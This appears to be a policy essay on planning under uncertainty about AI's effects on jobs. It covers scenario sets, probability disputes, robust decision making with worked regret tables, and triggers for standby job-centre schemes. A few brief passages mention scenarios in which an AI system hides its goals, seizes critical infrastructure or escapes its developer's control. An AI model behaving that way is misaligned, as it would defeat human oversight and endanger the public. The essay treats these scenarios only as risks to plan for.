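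Other revisions corrected contradictions between a scenario's story and its scores. The drafters raised the adoption score of "AI Disrupts the Workforce" from 3 to 5, because firms can't replace large numbers of workers with a technology that few of them use. They also lowered the safety score of "AI on a Knife Edge", a story about AI systems that might escape human control, from 4 out of 5 to 1. The experts who checked the scenarios in 2023 had missed these mistakes, which suggests that a ministry should ask somebody new to look for contradictions before it uses a set of scenarios.

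It is hard to say how far the first set of scenarios missed, because the scale changed between editions. In the new edition, even a capability score of 1 means systems substantially more capable than those of 2026. If drafters raise the lowest scenario with each edition, the set will always look up to date, and nobody will learn whether the earlier range was too narrow. The new minimum may already be too low. At a score of 1, AI in 2030 supports scientific discoveries but "cannot autonomously drive breakthroughs", yet three months after publication AI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The job losses in Slow Burn and Open Frontier could still prove right, since a breakthrough in mathematics is weak evidence about hiring in accounts departments.

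The ministry can make its own scenarios easier to check by including a few dated, measurable statements in each, such as "By the end of 2027, at least a tenth of call centres have closed". A vague statement like "AI causes significant disruption" fits almost any outcome.

### What experiments have found

Few experiments have tested scenario planning, and their participants are seldom officials. Philip Meissner and Torsten Wulf reported in 2013 that management students who completed a full scenario exercise made better decisions, and were less swayed by the wording of a problem, than students who used standard strategy tools. A classroom case is much simpler than a ministry's budget, so this is weak evidence about government.

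In 2015, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues came closer to real conditions by working with experienced professionals who were judging long-term investments. Using several scenarios did not make the professionals more or less confident on average. They thought better or worse of an investment depending on how it did in the scenario they had just considered, and after several scenarios they tended to prefer more flexible investments. That preference would push the labour ministry towards its standby plan, but the ministry would need to check whether the added flexibility is worth the cost, since it isn't always.

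Paul Schoemaker found in experiments published in 1993 that people gave wider ranges for uncertain quantities after working with several scenarios. Since experts' ranges are usually too narrow, this is probably an improvement.

The most worrying result comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock's *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He asked experts to think through many possible futures for a country, such as Quebec leaving Canada. The more detail they added, the more likely each future seemed, until their probabilities added up to well over 100%. Open-minded experts, who were usually the better forecasters, inflated their probabilities most.

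Details make a scenario easier to believe even though they make it less likely. In a study from the early 1980s, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. A second group estimated the chance that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and the two countries would then suspend relations. The invasion gave the second group a reason for the break, and their estimates were about three times as high.

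The same thing could happen to a sceptic on the ministry's panel. Suppose the sceptic starts with 80% on "AI falls short", 15% on "quick rehiring", 3% on "slow rehiring" and 2% on "pay falls". After a day spent discussing each future in detail, the sceptic's answers are 70%, 35%, 25% and 20%, which add up to 150%. Dividing each by 1.5 brings the total to 100%, but "slow rehiring" has still risen from 3% to 17% without any new evidence.

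Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a forecast. In November 2025 its writers added a note "to prevent misunderstandings". When they published, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, but their median dates were somewhat later. A forecaster's median is later than their most likely year when they think much later dates are also plausible, and a story set in one year can't show that.

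Officials can limit the damage by collecting probabilities before anyone drafts a story, as the ministry did. They can also give the dull futures as much space and detail as the dramatic ones, and remind readers that every added detail makes a story less likely.

### The middle scenario and the sponsor's choices

Readers who see three scenarios tend to treat the middle one as the forecast. Anthropic's exercise especially encourages this, because running the typical answers from its survey of US adults through the model gives a result close to the middle scenario, "substantial". But those answers are the public's guesses about AI, and the model's builders don't claim that the middle scenario is the most likely. For the ministry's panel, a middle scenario would describe an outcome that neither camp expects.

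An even number of scenarios, such as the OECD's four, has no obvious middle one, but this helps only a little because readers can still average them. Giving each scenario a different cause, as the ministry does, is more useful. For example, there is no sensible midpoint between a future in which people can't find work and one in which they find it at much lower pay.

Whoever funds a scenario exercise also influences which futures it includes. Gizmodo mocked Anthropic's model in a headline for leaving out the outcome in which everybody dies, and complained that even the bad scenarios came with good news about wealth. Anthropic acknowledges that the model omits catastrophic risks. The omission still matters, because an official who borrows the scenarios would miss a future like the one in the UK's set in which the leading AI system hides its goals and controls critical infrastructure.

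Whether a government could afford to support workers who lose income to AI depends on the country. In NPR's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark says of the company's extreme scenario that "policymakers should get ready to spend", since fast growth would bring in the tax revenue. Korinek and colleagues estimate that a transfer of about 9% of GDP would make up for everything office workers lose. In the UK's Transformation Economy scenario, however, mass layoffs come with weaker growth, because unemployed people spend less and most of the profits go to companies overseas. Tax revenue falls while the welfare bill rises. A finance minister outside the United States who planned with Anthropic's extreme scenario could badly overestimate what the government could afford.

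Government sponsors also choose which scenarios to use. The UK health department assumed AI would be highly capable and used only the Augmented Growth, Transformation Economy and Take-Off scenarios. That was a defensible way to test its plans against major change, but the department can't use these scenarios to see which investments would be wasted if AI progress slowed. Neutral drafters probably don't exist, so the best protection against bias on a split panel is to let each camp write its own scenario, with no power to veto the others. A reviewer from outside both camps can then look for outcomes that neither wanted to write about.

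### The dispute over probabilities

Most of these exercises don't assign probabilities to their scenarios. The Government Office for Science leaves likelihood out of its report because, it argues, calculating probabilities can't resolve this kind of uncertainty. Its scenarios also overlap, and the future could start as one and turn into another, so their probabilities wouldn't have to add up to 100%. Printing a low probability such as 5% next to a scenario may also lead a busy minister to ignore it.

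But readers who don't get probabilities make up their own. Someone who gives the UK's five scenarios equal weight would put a 40% chance on recession-level unemployment or worse, because it occurs in two of them. If the drafters had added another mild scenario, the same reader would get 33%. Both figures would come from the number of scenarios, without anyone having argued for them. The Bayesian argument for pooling applies here too, since any decision the minister makes implies some view of the odds.

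The two sides are partly arguing about different things. It makes more sense to ask for the probability of a measurable outcome that several stories share than for the probability of one detailed story, because the chance that every detail comes true is tiny. The ministry can leave the four stories without numbers and print beside them each camp's probability that unemployment will pass 8%, which is 5% for the sceptics and 70% for the concerned camp. The same page should also state that the job centres would turn away 1.8 million people in "slow rehiring", so that the minister does not drop that story because of the sceptics' 5%.

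## Choosing a policy that holds up whichever side is right

The labour ministry has four scenarios, two camps that disagree about how likely they are, and a decision due within six months. Officials usually settle the probabilities first and then work out the best policy for them. When the panel is split, they never reach the second step. Robust decision making (RDM) reverses the order. Officials start with the available policies, find the futures in which each one does badly, and look for a policy that does acceptably in nearly all futures. They ask how likely the bad futures are only at the end, when the answer may no longer affect the choice.

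The RAND researchers who developed the method call the usual order "agree on assumptions" and their own "agree on decisions". The idea grew out of an argument at RAND in the early 1980s about computer simulations of battles. While a British task force was sailing to the Falkland Islands in 1982, critics of the simulations challenged the people who ran them to predict the war. They declined because they thought the models were useful for insight, not prediction. The critics wanted to know what insight from an unreliable model was worth. RDM is one answer. By running a combat model thousands of times with different assumptions, analysts can learn which assumptions a war plan depends on, even if the model can't predict the winner. They call this exploratory modelling.

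People who dislike a policy but can't find fault with it often attack the forecast behind it, and on AI they can always find an expert with a different forecast. That attack is much weaker when officials chose the policy because it copes with both sides' forecasts.

### Finding the futures in which a policy fails

RDM has five steps, and the ministry could carry out a small version on a spreadsheet. Officials first frame the decision by listing the uncertainties they can't control, the policies they could adopt, the relationships that link these to outcomes, and the measures of success. The ministry's uncertainties are how many office workers AI displaces by 2030 and what share of them are still out of work a year later. Multiplying the two gives the number of extra claimants. The current job centres succeed if that number is 1.2 million or less.

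Next, officials test each policy against many possible futures. A large study would use a simulation model and let a computer pick thousands of combinations, but 25 futures are enough to illustrate the method in the ministry example. The table shows the number of extra claimants in each future, in millions.

| Office workers displaced | 20% still out of work | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
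| 1 million | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| 2 million | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1.0 | 1.2 |
| 3 million | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| 4 million | 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 5 million | 1.0 | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

The "quick rehiring" scenario is the cell with 3 million workers displaced and 20% still out of work, and "slow rehiring" is the bottom right cell. Current capacity fails in nine of the 25 futures.

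The next step is scenario discovery, a statistical search for a short description of the futures in which a policy fails. The most common algorithm starts with all the futures and repeatedly trims a thin slice off one edge, choosing the slice whose removal most increases the share of failures among the rest. Analysts judge the description by its density, the share of the futures it describes that are failures, and its coverage, the share of all failures that it includes. "At least 3 million displaced and at least 40% still out of work" describes nine futures, eight of which are failures, so its density is 89%. Its coverage is also 89%. Raising the first condition to 4 million increases density to 100% but lowers coverage to 67%.

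In ordinary scenario planning, drafters choose which futures to describe. This method instead describes the conditions under which the policy fails, and both camps can check that description without saying how likely those conditions are. Officials can also see that they need to measure both job losses and how quickly displaced workers are rehired. The job centres cope even with 5 million displaced workers if only 20% stay unemployed for a year, as the sceptics predict, and they cope at any rehiring speed in the table if only 2 million lose their jobs.

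### Costs and regrets

In the fourth step officials compare trade-offs, and in the fifth they use what they have learned to design a better policy and start again. To keep the arithmetic short, the ministry can consider only two futures, a mild one in which the current job centres can meet demand and a severe one with 3 million extra claimants. The costs below are invented. They are in billions of dollars and include public spending and the harm to people whom job centres turn away.

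Suppose the ministry starts with three options: wait, build a mid-sized permanent scheme, or build a large permanent one. Waiting is disastrous in the severe scenario, and the permanent schemes waste a lot of money in the mild one. To address both problems, the ministry can add the standby scheme, which costs little until layoffs begin.

A policy's regret in a given world is its cost there minus the lowest cost any available policy would have there. That lowest cost is 1 in the mild world and 20 in the severe one.

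| Policy | Cost if mild | Cost if severe | Regret if mild | Regret if severe | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 60 | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Mid-sized permanent scheme | 15 | 35 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Large permanent scheme | 30 | 20 | 29 | 0 | 29 |
| Standby scheme with a trigger | 4 | 25 | 3 | 5 | 5 |

The minimax regret rule, which the statistician Leonard Savage proposed in 1951, picks the policy whose largest regret is smallest. Without the standby scheme, it picks the mid-sized policy, whose largest regret is 15. With the standby scheme available, it picks that instead, and the largest regret falls to 5. Most of the gain came from designing a better option, and the rule itself contributed very little.

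The standby scheme also does well by the ordinary test of expected cost. If q is the probability of the severe world, the expected costs are:

wait = 1 + 59q

mid-sized = 15 + 20q

large = 30 − 10q

standby = 4 + 21q

Standby is cheaper than waiting when q is above 3/38, or about 8%, and cheaper than the large scheme when q is below 26/31, or about 84%. It is also cheaper than the mid-sized scheme in both worlds. So an official who is confident only that the chance of the severe world is between 8% and 84% has enough information to choose standby.

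The two camps do not quite agree, though. If the severe world is the one in which unemployment passes 8%, the concerned camp gives it a 70% chance. By its reckoning, standby costs 18.7 billion on average, the large scheme 23 billion and waiting 42.3 billion. The sceptics give it 5%, which is below the range in which standby costs least. By their reckoning, waiting costs 3.95 billion and standby 5.05 billion, so they should still prefer to wait. But standby would cost the sceptics only 1.1 billion more than waiting in expectation, while waiting would cost the concerned camp 23.6 billion more than standby. An agreement on decisions usually gives one camp its favourite and the other something it considers slightly wasteful.

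### If the trigger fires late

The standby scheme depends on officials noticing the layoffs in time. RAND's planners call an assumption like this "load-bearing" because the plan fails if it is wrong. Suppose the ministry's statistics lag, the trigger fires months late, and the scheme costs 45 in the severe world. The last column gives the regrets with the large scheme removed, in case parliament rules it out.

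| Policy | Cost if mild | Cost if severe | Largest regret | Largest regret without the large scheme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait | 1 | 60 | 40 | 25 |
| Mid-sized permanent scheme | 15 | 35 | 15 | 14 |
| Large permanent scheme | 30 | 20 | 29 | |
| Standby scheme, late trigger | 4 | 45 | 25 | 10 |

The mid-sized scheme is now the minimax-regret choice, although it does not have the lowest expected cost at any probability of the severe world. Waiting is cheapest below 17%, standby from 17% to 51%, and the large scheme above 51%. The mid-sized scheme comes closest at 51%, where its expected cost is 25.2, compared with about 24.9 for standby and the large scheme.

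The mid-sized scheme does worse than another scheme at each probability. If costs are proportional to population, the ministry could also run the standby scheme in regions with 59% of the people and the large scheme everywhere else. This would cost less than the mid-sized scheme in both the mild world (14.7) and the severe one (34.8).

Deleting the large scheme exposes a further problem with the rule. The cheapest remaining policy in the severe world then costs 35 instead of 20, so every remaining policy's regret there falls by 15. The largest regret is now 10 for standby and 14 for the mid-sized scheme, so the rule switches to standby even though neither policy has changed. An official would have to explain to the minister that standby is now better than the mid-sized scheme because a third scheme, which nobody had chosen, is no longer available.

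A late trigger matters more to the concerned camp than to the sceptics. For the sceptics, it raises the expected cost of standby by only 1 billion. The concerned camp would switch to the large scheme if it put the chance of the trigger firing late in the severe world above about 31%.

### The Bayesian critique

A Bayesian, who chooses the policy with the best expected result, would say the flip shows a flaw in minimax regret, because a choice between two policies shouldn't depend on a third that nobody wants. The Bayesian would also object that no coherent set of beliefs could justify choosing a policy that isn't best at any probability.

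The Bayesian also objects that robust methods rely on hidden probabilities. Suppose the harm from an AI catastrophe is 100 and the earlier safety rule costs one-twentieth of that. Adopting the rule brings a regret of 5 if no catastrophe was coming, and rejecting it brings a regret of 95 if one was. An official using minimax regret would therefore adopt the rule, and would do so at any cost up to 50. An official who thought the catastrophe had a 50% chance would do the same, but neither camp's median is anywhere near 50%. The same reasoning would justify paying almost half the value of the world to prevent any world-ending disaster that somebody could describe, however unlikely.

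Counting futures, like counting scenarios, relies on unstated probabilities. Adding rows for 6 and 7 million displaced workers to the ministry's first table would raise the share of futures in which current capacity fails from 36% to 51%.

The choice of policy also depends on the decision rule. Between them, four respectable rules with long histories in decision theory recommend every policy on the list. In the table with the late trigger, minimising the worst case favours the large scheme, whose worst cost is 30. Minimax regret favours the mid-sized scheme. Equal weights on the two worlds favour standby, with an average cost of 24.5 against 25 for either permanent scheme. An optimistic rule that puts 90% of the weight on each policy's best result favours waiting.

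Defenders of RDM have good answers to some of these objections. They rarely choose a policy by minimax regret. More often they run the calculation over many sets of probabilities and report the range in which each policy comes out best, such as 8% to 84% for standby. A Bayesian can accept that as an ordinary check on how much the answer depends on the probabilities. It's also more useful than a single estimate when the experts can't agree on one.

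They can also point out that a real ministry can redesign its policies, and that this is the right response to the late trigger. Suppose the ministry keeps a small permanent staff in the standby scheme, so that a late trigger does less damage, and the costs become 8 in the mild world and 32 in the severe one. The scheme's largest regret is then 12, the smallest on the list. This version is the cheapest for any probability between 24% and 65%, and minimax regret picks it whether or not the large scheme is available. The dispute over decision rules matters less once somebody has found a better policy. A Bayesian can look for better policies too, but one who begins with an agreed forecast has less reason to study the futures in which the favourite policy fails.

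A more philosophical defence appeals to ambiguity aversion. Many people would rather bet on drawing a red ball from an urn they know is half red than from one whose mixture they don't know, and governments might reasonably be cautious in the same way when the odds are unknown. There is solid evidence that people have this preference, but it could still be a mistake, and whether it is a good rule for public decisions is still vigorously debated.

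On balance, the Bayesian is right that minimax regret shouldn't decide the final choice, but the defenders are right that the rest of the procedure is useful. The ministry should use regrets to find each policy's weak point, then choose by comparing the policies' expected costs over the whole range of probabilities its experts hold.

### The record in water and climate policy

One of the most thorough applications is on the Colorado River, which serves nearly 40 million people in the south-western United States. In 2010 seven states and the federal Bureau of Reclamation began a study of the river's next 50 years. The bureau had RAND test RDM in a pilot, then used it for the study's main analysis. Analysts combined historical flows, reconstructions of the ancient climate and climate projections with six scenarios for water demand and two for how the reservoirs would operate. They ran the bureau's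 planning model through each of the resulting 23,508 futures, month by month, to 2060.

One goal was to keep the surface of Lake Mead, the largest reservoir, above 1,000 feet. Scenario discovery showed that the existing system was likely to miss this goal if the river's long-run flow averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year and flow during an eight-year drought averaged less than 13 million. (An acre-foot is enough water to cover an acre to a depth of one foot.) The historical record included similar conditions, so the states didn't have to agree about climate change to take the weakness seriously.

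The analysts then tested four packages of measures such as desalination, wastewater reuse and conservation. Each package added one measure at a time, whenever lake levels or recent flows fell below set thresholds. In the futures with declining flows, the two packages that best protected Lake Mead cost between $5.5 billion and $7.5 billion a year. One that favoured the environment cost about $5 billion and protected the lake less well. Evan Bloom's follow-up work in 2015 found the same pattern as in the ministry's first table. Changing nothing led to the most regret in dry futures, building everything led to the most in wet ones, and measures with triggers did tolerably well in both. No single set of triggers was best in every future. In many of the driest futures, none of the packages was enough.

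The states went ahead with the least-regret measures, but these weren't enough to prevent a shortage. In August 2021, nearly a decade after the analysts identified the weakness, the bureau declared the first official shortage on the lower river, and in July 2022 Lake Mead fell to about 1,040 feet. Nobody knows how low it would have fallen without the study.

RDM has a longer history in climate policy. An early study compared carbon taxes, subsidies for clean technology, both together and neither. The model had 30 uncertain inputs, and the researchers kept 1,611 futures that reproduced the economic record from 1950 to 2000 but whose emissions differed by up to a factor of ten by the middle of this century. Combining taxes and subsidies was the most robust choice, both by minimax regret and by the number of futures with low regret. In 2016 Edmundo Molina-Perez tested seven international policies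 for spreading clean energy across 12 climate models and 300 combinations of technological assumptions. No single policy was robust, so he worked out the conditions under which governments should move from a carbon tax alone to broader packages.

In the most recent example, *Robustness to Model Uncertainties Drives More Rapid CO2 Emissions Reductions*, Rennels, Errickson and colleagues (2026) assembled 100 versions of the models that economists use to weigh the costs of cutting emissions against the damage from warming. They found the best path of emission cuts for each version, then tested all 100 paths in all 100 versions. The path with the smallest maximum regret reaches net zero emissions in 2050. The path that maximises the expected result, with every version given equal probability, gets there nearly 30 years later. On the 2050 path, peak warming ranges from 1.8°C to 2.6°C depending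 on which model is right. Across all 10,000 combinations of path and version, it ranges from 1.8°C to 5°C.

This is because emitting about 500 billion tonnes of carbon too much leads, on average, to four times as much regret as emitting the same amount too little, and the largest regret is about 15 times as large. Most of this difference comes from models in which warming permanently slows economic growth, which is one of the points economists dispute.

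Caution probably doesn't explain the whole 30-year gap, though. Rennels and colleagues also looked for the path with the lowest average regret, and it too reaches zero in 2050. That is odd, because ranking policies by average regret should give the same order as ranking them by average result. In the ministry's tables, for example, average regret with equal weights is always 10.5 less than average cost. Part of the gap probably comes from some other difference between the two calculations, such as the restriction to 100 candidate paths or the scale used to measure regret.

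Evidence that RDM improves decisions is thin. The Water Utility Climate Alliance, a group of ten large American utilities, recommends RDM and related methods as best practice, which suggests that their users find them helpful. More direct evidence comes from an experiment that Min Gong, Robert Lempert and colleagues published in 2017, in which participants recommended a way to manage a fishery using either a set of scenarios or a probabilistic forecast. Those with scenarios more often chose strategies that did well across the whole range of futures, apparently because they paid more attention to the worst cases. But Lempert is one of RDM's developers, and the experiment didn't show that robust choices turn out better. Nobody has compared the results of public decisions made with RDM and without it, and it's hard to see how anyone could, because large decisions are few and take decades to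 play out.

### DeepMind's "least regret" assessment

The closest thing to an official answer on AI comes from a company. In a paper that accompanies their essay on 11 policies, Jacobs and Imas assess 24 policies on work, welfare and taxation across futures ranging from mild, temporary disruption to a theoretical economy with almost no paid work. They recommend a phased, "least regret" strategy built around a negative income tax and supported by targeted industrial policy.

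A negative income tax pays people whose income falls below a set level. Suppose the government guarantees $12,000 a year and withdraws 50 cents for each dollar earned. A person with no earnings gets $12,000, one who earns $10,000 gets $7,000, and payments stop at $24,000. This suits a divided panel because spending rises when people lose their income and falls when they find work, so no official has to notice the layoffs in time. It also helps people in the ministry's "pay falls" scenario, whom job centres can't help. But it pays many people who were poor before AI arrived, so in the mild world it would cost far more than a standby scheme. Whether that counts as waste is a question of values.

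Jacobs and Imas reached their recommendation with what they call an "automated, multi-agent evaluation methodology". In such evaluations, several AI agents, typically language models with different assigned roles, assess each option, and software combines their assessments. The output is more like a panel's opinions than a simulation of 24 policies in a working economy. An official relying on it should ask for the agents' instructions and the scores in each scenario, and ask how much the ranking changes when the evaluation is repeated.

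Research on AI agents gives some reason for caution. *Simulating AI Policy with Multi-Agent LLMs* (2026) describes a test with 1,260 AI policies and 711 expert analyses. Models were given only evidence from before each decision and had to forecast whether the policy would pass, whom it would affect and in which direction. In three families of language models, splitting the reasoning among agents that played the different parties gave worse forecasts than a single prompt that covered all the parties and included concrete precedents. The paper also cites a review of 35 studies that used AI agents to simulate people, 15 of which checked their results only for plausibility. This evidence is indirect, because forecasting whether a bill passes is a different task from judging a tax in an economy without work. But judgments about such a tax can't be checked against events, as these forecasts can.

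A least-regret result depends on which policies are on the list, so an official should check whether the negative income tax still comes first in the ministry's tables after some of the other 23 policies are removed. The result also depends on the most extreme future, an economy with almost no paid work. The stakes are by far the largest there, so any rule based on the largest regret will tend to favour policies that do well in that future, however unlikely it is. Panelists who think it impossible could fairly ask for the ranking without it.

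Jacobs and Imas both work for Google DeepMind, Jacobs as an economist and research scientist and Imas as director of AGI economics. The company builds the technology whose effects the policies are meant to soften, and it has an interest in remedies that let development continue. That doesn't make the analysis wrong, and governments considered negative income taxes long before AI companies did. *The Politics of Jobless Prosperity*, an essay critical of AI companies' redistribution proposals in general, argues that the people affected usually have to win a new social contract from the powerful, and that one handed down in a policy memo won't last. It also argues that nobody yet knows what an AGI economy would look like. Robust methods are designed for that uncertainty, but they do nothing about the first objection. Jacobs and Imas do count agency and democratic empowerment among their criteria,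 alongside welfare, durability across scenarios and feasibility. A ministry could test for bias by having a trade union and an employers' group each set the weights on those criteria, then checking whether the same policy still ranks first.

### Whether anyone has built a full model for AI

Advocates of exploratory modelling for AI governance were still calling in 2026 for someone to build the first such model. Several pieces of work come close, but none does everything the Colorado study did. That study ran rival policies through thousands of futures, described the futures in which they failed, and used the description to improve the policies.

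*The Human Utility Factor* (2026) looks most like a counterexample. It simulates an economy in which a government caps automation and sets a minimum share of people in retraining or transitional work, firms choose how fast to automate, and the population decides how much to retrain. The study covers a grid of 75,000 points, but these are combinations of decisions, not different assumptions about how AI will affect the economy. It looks for the decisions that score best on a single measure of welfare, and checks the result by comparing two kinds of simulated decision maker, one that follows formulas and one that learns by trial and error. Their agreement would show that the optimum is right for this model, but not that the model is accurate.

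Dynan, Elmendorf and Sheiner (2026), in *How Might Fiscal Policy Respond to the Rise of Artificial Intelligence?*, examine the US federal budget over 30 years in only four scenarios. They don't assign them probabilities, and they conclude that policies that are robust across scenarios would be especially valuable. In the mildest scenario, AI adds half a percentage point a year to productivity growth and everyone gains in proportion. In the harshest, AI adds a full point a year, the number of workers falls by 6%, and all the extra income goes to the richest owners of capital.

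The mildest scenario shows how an optimistic forecast can depend on an assumption that is easy to miss. Federal debt is on course to rise from 101% of GDP to 175%, and faster growth would cut the final figure by 39 percentage points. But 30 of those points come from assuming that spending grows more slowly than the economy, so that pensions and public services fall behind other people's incomes. Dynan and colleagues point out that past governments have generally not let this happen. A finance ministry that planned to use this windfall to support people harmed by AI might find that it had already spent the money on keeping services in line with incomes.

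The four scenarios leave out the case in which AI has only small effects, because it would raise no new problems for the budget. That is a serious gap in a test of robustness, since many sceptics expect this future and an expensive new programme would look most wasteful in it. A policy could work well in all four scenarios and still waste money if the sceptics are right.

Anthropic sorts its economic policy ideas into three groups by the scale of AI's effects, and one group is for "nearly all scenarios". The sorting may be sensible, but it isn't based on a model that would show under what conditions an idea stops working. Anthropic, like DeepMind, also has an interest in the outcome.

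Researchers who work on AI policy know about RDM. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* (2026), for example, cites RAND's guide to the method and a 2025 study that used it to evaluate British state support for nuclear power. But they lack a model that people on both sides would accept as a starting point. The Colorado study could use the bureau's existing planning model of a river that hydrologists had measured for decades.

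For the economic dispute, the model by Korinek and colleagues is a promising candidate. It has three scenarios, but a computer could generate thousands. Acemoglu and Cunningham both commented on an earlier version, though neither necessarily endorses it. Analysts would have to add policies, which the model lacks, and find the conditions under which each one fails. Sceptics who think its equations exaggerate AI's effects could supply a rival model, and the analysts could run every policy through both, as Rennels and colleagues ran theirs through 100.

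No model of that kind exists for catastrophe, not even a disputed one. Officials can still look for measures that both sides would support. The safety rule divides the camps, but a programme of audits and emergency drills might not. If it halved the chance of catastrophe and cost one two-thousandth as much as the harm a catastrophe would do, it would be worth having at any probability of catastrophe above 0.1%. The sceptics' median estimate is 0.12%, so the median member of each camp could support it.

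## Setting the conditions for changing course

The standby scheme works only if somebody notices the layoffs in time and acts. It needs a trigger, an observable condition set in advance that starts a prepared action or a policy review.

In 2001, Warren Walker, Adnan Rahman and Jonathan Cave described a way to plan around triggers that became known as Dynamic Adaptive Planning. Officials adopt a policy now, list the assumptions that could make it fail if they turn out to be wrong, choose an indicator for each one, and prepare the responses in advance. The ministry's plan might look like this.

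| Part of the plan | The ministry's version |
|---|---|
| What it does now | Trains reserve staff and takes options on buildings |
| What it prepares | A standby scheme that can open within six months |
| What it watches | The monthly number of job-centre claimants whose last job was in an office |
| The trigger | A rise of 300,000 within any six months |
| Who declares it met | The head of the national statistics office |
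| What happens by default | The scheme opens unless parliament votes within 30 days to stop it |
| When the plan expires | At the end of 2030, unless parliament renews it |

The default matters because experts will still disagree about the evidence when the trigger is met. Without a default, the minister would have to find the money and the votes while they argue. The expiry date forces somebody to check whether the indicator still measures the right thing.

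Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues added a map of policy pathways in 2013. Each policy on the map has a tipping point, the condition under which it stops meeting its goal, and the map shows which other policies officials could still switch to. The current job centres reach their tipping point at 1.2 million extra claimants. The concerned camp expects this to happen before 2030 and the sceptics think it probably never will, but they can agree on the number. The map also shows which choices rule out others. If the ministry sold its spare buildings to save money, it could no longer switch to the standby scheme.

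The trigger has to come well before the tipping point. Suppose claimants rise by 100,000 a month in a severe scenario. After the first 300,000, the job centres are nine months from the tipping point. The ministry needs all nine, because the figures take two months to publish, parliament has one month to object, and the scheme takes six months to open.

### How one signal moves both camps

Before any data come in, the camps agree on how reliable the signal is. As an invented example, suppose they accept that it would appear by mid-2029 in 90% of severe worlds, where unemployment passes 8% in 2030, and in 10% of mild ones. If the signal appears, each expert multiplies their odds of a severe world by 90/10, or 9. If it doesn't, they multiply them by 10/90, or one-ninth. A sceptic who starts at 5% has odds of 1 to 19. If the signal appears, those odds become 9 to 19, or a probability of 32%.

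| Chance of a severe world | Now | If the signal appears | If it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptical camp's average | 5% | 32% | 0.6% |
| Concerned camp's average | 70% | 95% | 21% |
| A very concerned member | 90% | 99% | 50% |

The camps remain far apart on the forecast, but 17 of the 20 experts said they would pay for extra job-centre capacity if the chance of a severe world were 30%. Both camps' average forecasts would be above 30% if the signal appears and below it if it doesn't. Without the signal, the very concerned member would still put the chance at 50% and want the scheme, but most of the panel would agree on what to do.

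A panel can agree on the signal's reliability more easily than on the forecast, because nobody has to change their view of the future. A sceptic can think mass unemployment very unlikely and still accept that it would almost certainly show up in the claims figures. Officials can also check the 10% false-alarm rate against records of how often claims have risen that fast in ordinary times. They can't check the 90% detection rate the same way, because no country has been through a severe AI shock. A sceptic who dislikes the scheme could also exaggerate the false-alarm rate. At 20% instead of 10%, the signal would raise the sceptical camp's estimate only to 19%, too low to justify opening the scheme.

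### Early warnings and false alarms

A lower trigger gives more warning but causes more false alarms. In the earlier calculation, a late trigger added $20 billion to the cost of a severe world. Suppose a false alarm costs $2 billion. The last two columns show the expected cost of both kinds of error, in billions of dollars, using each camp's average forecast.

| Rise in six months | Severe worlds with a timely warning | Mild worlds with a false alarm | Cost, by the sceptics' forecast | Cost, by the concerned camp's forecast |
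|---|---|---|---|---|
| 150,000 | 97% | 35% | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 300,000 | 90% | 10% | 0.29 | 1.46 |
| 450,000 | 30% | 2% | 0.74 | 9.81 |

Both camps prefer a trigger of 300,000 over one of 450,000, but the concerned camp would rather have 150,000. A trigger that low wouldn't persuade the sceptics. Reaching it would raise their average forecast only from 5% to 13%, and a parliament that listened to them would probably vote to stop the scheme.

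Waiting for better evidence can weaken the case for acting, because a policy may do less good if it comes late. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, compare AI policy with border closures in a pandemic, which do the most good early, when governments know least.

### Triggers outside AI

The Thames Estuary 2100 plan, which the British government approved in 2012, is a good example from flood defence. Nobody knew how fast the sea would rise, so the Environment Agency planned modest improvements first and listed larger options, including a new barrier, for later. It tracks ten indicators, such as sea level and the condition of the defences, and holds a full review every ten years. After the first review, it brought forward the date for raising defences upstream of the Thames Barrier from 2065 to 2050. The plan already included the work, so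 the agency only had to change a date. A labour ministry couldn't wait ten years between reviews, because unemployment can rise in months.

The American Extended Benefits programme, created in 1970, is closer to what the ministry needs. It gives jobless people extra weeks of benefits when unemployment in their state is high enough. In 1981, as a recession was beginning, Congress raised the state threshold from 4% to 5% and abolished the national trigger. The state trigger counts only people who claim unemployment insurance, so it became harder to reach as fewer jobless people claimed it, and few states reached it in the recession of 1990–91. Congress passed a temporary programme in November 1991, eight months after the recession had ended.

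The programme's standard trigger requires a state's unemployment rate to be at least 20% higher than in the previous two years. After 2008, unemployment stayed high for years and no longer counted as a rise, so in 2010 Congress let states look back three years instead.

Claudia Sahm, then an economist at the Federal Reserve, proposed in 2019 that the US government automatically send money to households early in a recession. Payments would start when the three-month average unemployment rate rose half a percentage point above its low in the previous year. The rate met that condition in July 2024, partly because the workforce had grown, but no recession followed. If Congress had adopted the proposal, the false alarm would have cost roughly $200 billion.

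Either design could support people who lose work to AI, but a trigger based on fast rises can miss slow ones. If unemployment rose by 0.4 points a year, it would go from 4% to 8% in a decade without ever meeting Sahm's condition. The ministry's trigger has the same weakness, since a rise of 40,000 claimants a month would never reach 300,000 in six months. The ministry therefore adds a second condition, a total rise of 800,000, which at that pace would be met ten months before the job centres fill up.

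Unemployment figures miss people who leave the labour force or take worse-paid jobs, and young people who never get a first job may not qualify for benefits. The ministry could therefore also watch the employment rate of recent graduates and the pay of rehired workers. The negative income tax that Jacobs and Imas recommend needs no trigger.

### Thresholds in AI companies' safety policies

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have safety policies with capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which a company promises stronger safeguards. *The coordination gap in frontier AI safety policies* describes these thresholds as clear internal triggers, backed by firm promises to hold back a model that lacks the safeguards. But the policies cover only what happens inside the company. Cloud providers, power companies and ministries have not agreed what they would do if a model escaped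 its developer's control. The paper proposes a public registry in which all of them would file their triggers, responses and budgets in advance. Some might also post a bond, which they would lose if they failed to act.

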